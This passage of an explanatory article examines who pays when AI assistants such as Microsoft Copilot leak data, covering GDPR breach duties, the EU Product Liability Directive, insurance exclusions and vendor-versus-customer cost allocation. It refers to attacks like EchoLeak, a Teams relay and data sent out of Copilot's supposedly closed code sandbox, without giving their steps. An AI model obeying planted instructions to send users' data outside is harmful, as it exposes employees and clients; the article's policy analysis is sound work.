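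These rights are of little use until somebody discovers the leak. Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. The controller then normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the employees if the risk to them is high. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Articles 28, 32 or 33.

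All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of a breach, and a flaw that nobody exploited isn't a breach. Microsoft therefore had no duty under Article 33 to warn customers about EchoLeak if, as it says, no customer's data had leaked. But if data had leaked without anybody noticing, the deadlines wouldn't have started either.

The GDPR also protects only people's personal data. If the client's file had contained engineering drawings or the price in the manager's supply contract, her company would have to rely on its confidentiality agreement with the bureau, and perhaps on trade secrets law. A summary with a false termination date leaks no personal data either, so the company that believed it bears the loss unless a contract assigns that loss to someone else.

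#### Why product liability rarely helps

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. A cybersecurity weakness can be a defect. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, or reduce it because a criminal also contributed to the damage. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, but lawyers may disagree about when an online service that its vendor changes every week came onto the market.

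However, the directive compensates only natural persons, so neither the bureau nor the manager's company can claim under it. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that aren't used for professional purposes. Under the preamble, purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't by themselves justify a claim. An employee whose salary was leaked would therefore get nothing under the directive unless the leak had made her ill.

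In 2025, the European Commission dropped a proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people to prove who had caused them harm.

#### What insurers exclude

The bureau's general liability policy probably won't pay, because many such policies already exclude data breaches, and insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A bureau with that clause in its professional policy could lose its cover for the client's claim merely because Copilot was involved.

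A cyber policy is more likely to cover the leak, because it insures against data theft. The insurer might still dispute a claim over the stranger's email, because some policies define an insured event as a network break-in or a stolen password, and neither happened at the bureau. Some insurers have removed this doubt, including Coalition, which in 2024 added wording that treats a security failure involving AI as an insured event. The same leak may therefore be fully insured at one bureau and uninsured at another, perhaps because of a definition that neither had thought about when it bought Copilot.

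### Should vendors pay more?

A common principle in the economics of law is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For the leaks in the Copilot demonstrations, that is usually the vendor. Customers could not have closed the Teams relay themselves, but Microsoft could close it for all of them at once. Microsoft also has the best logs, and it learned of each flaw months before its customers did. Apart from the damage to its reputation, a cap of €18,000 gives it little financial reason to look for the next relay.

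Gruss's account of EchoLeak is the vendor's best defence. He told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and there are so many places to attack. If even a careful vendor can't prevent every theft, making it pay for all of them would work more like insurance than an incentive. That insurance would also be hard to price, because customers pay the same fee whether their mailboxes contain routine invitations or merger plans, and the vendor can't read the mailboxes to find out which customers are the greater risk.

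The case for making the customer pay is that some choices are the customer's alone. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, argues that after Microsoft fixes a flaw, customers are still responsible for their configurations, their exposed data and the damage the next flaw can do. The bureau chose to connect the assistant to a mailbox containing other people's salary details. If Microsoft paid for every leak, the bureau would have less reason to check which of its folders are open to all staff.

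This argument is stronger for permissions than for the routes by which data can leave. An administrator can find and close an open folder today. But Microsoft stated in its documentation that Copilot's code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, and Cato's team was able to send data out of it. A bureau that relied on the documentation had made no mistake. It seems reasonable for the vendor to pay, above the present caps, when data leave by a route it had described as closed, and for the customer to pay for any part of the loss caused by access its staff never needed. A court would often struggle to separate the two, since a leak through a faulty sandbox is worse when the clerk can open everything.

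Better records would help regardless of who bears the losses. If vendors gave each customer a searchable log of the outside addresses that the assistant and its supporting services contacted on the customer's behalf, the bureau could check after each announced flaw whether it had to call the manager's company. Her colleagues would then know whether to watch their bank accounts.
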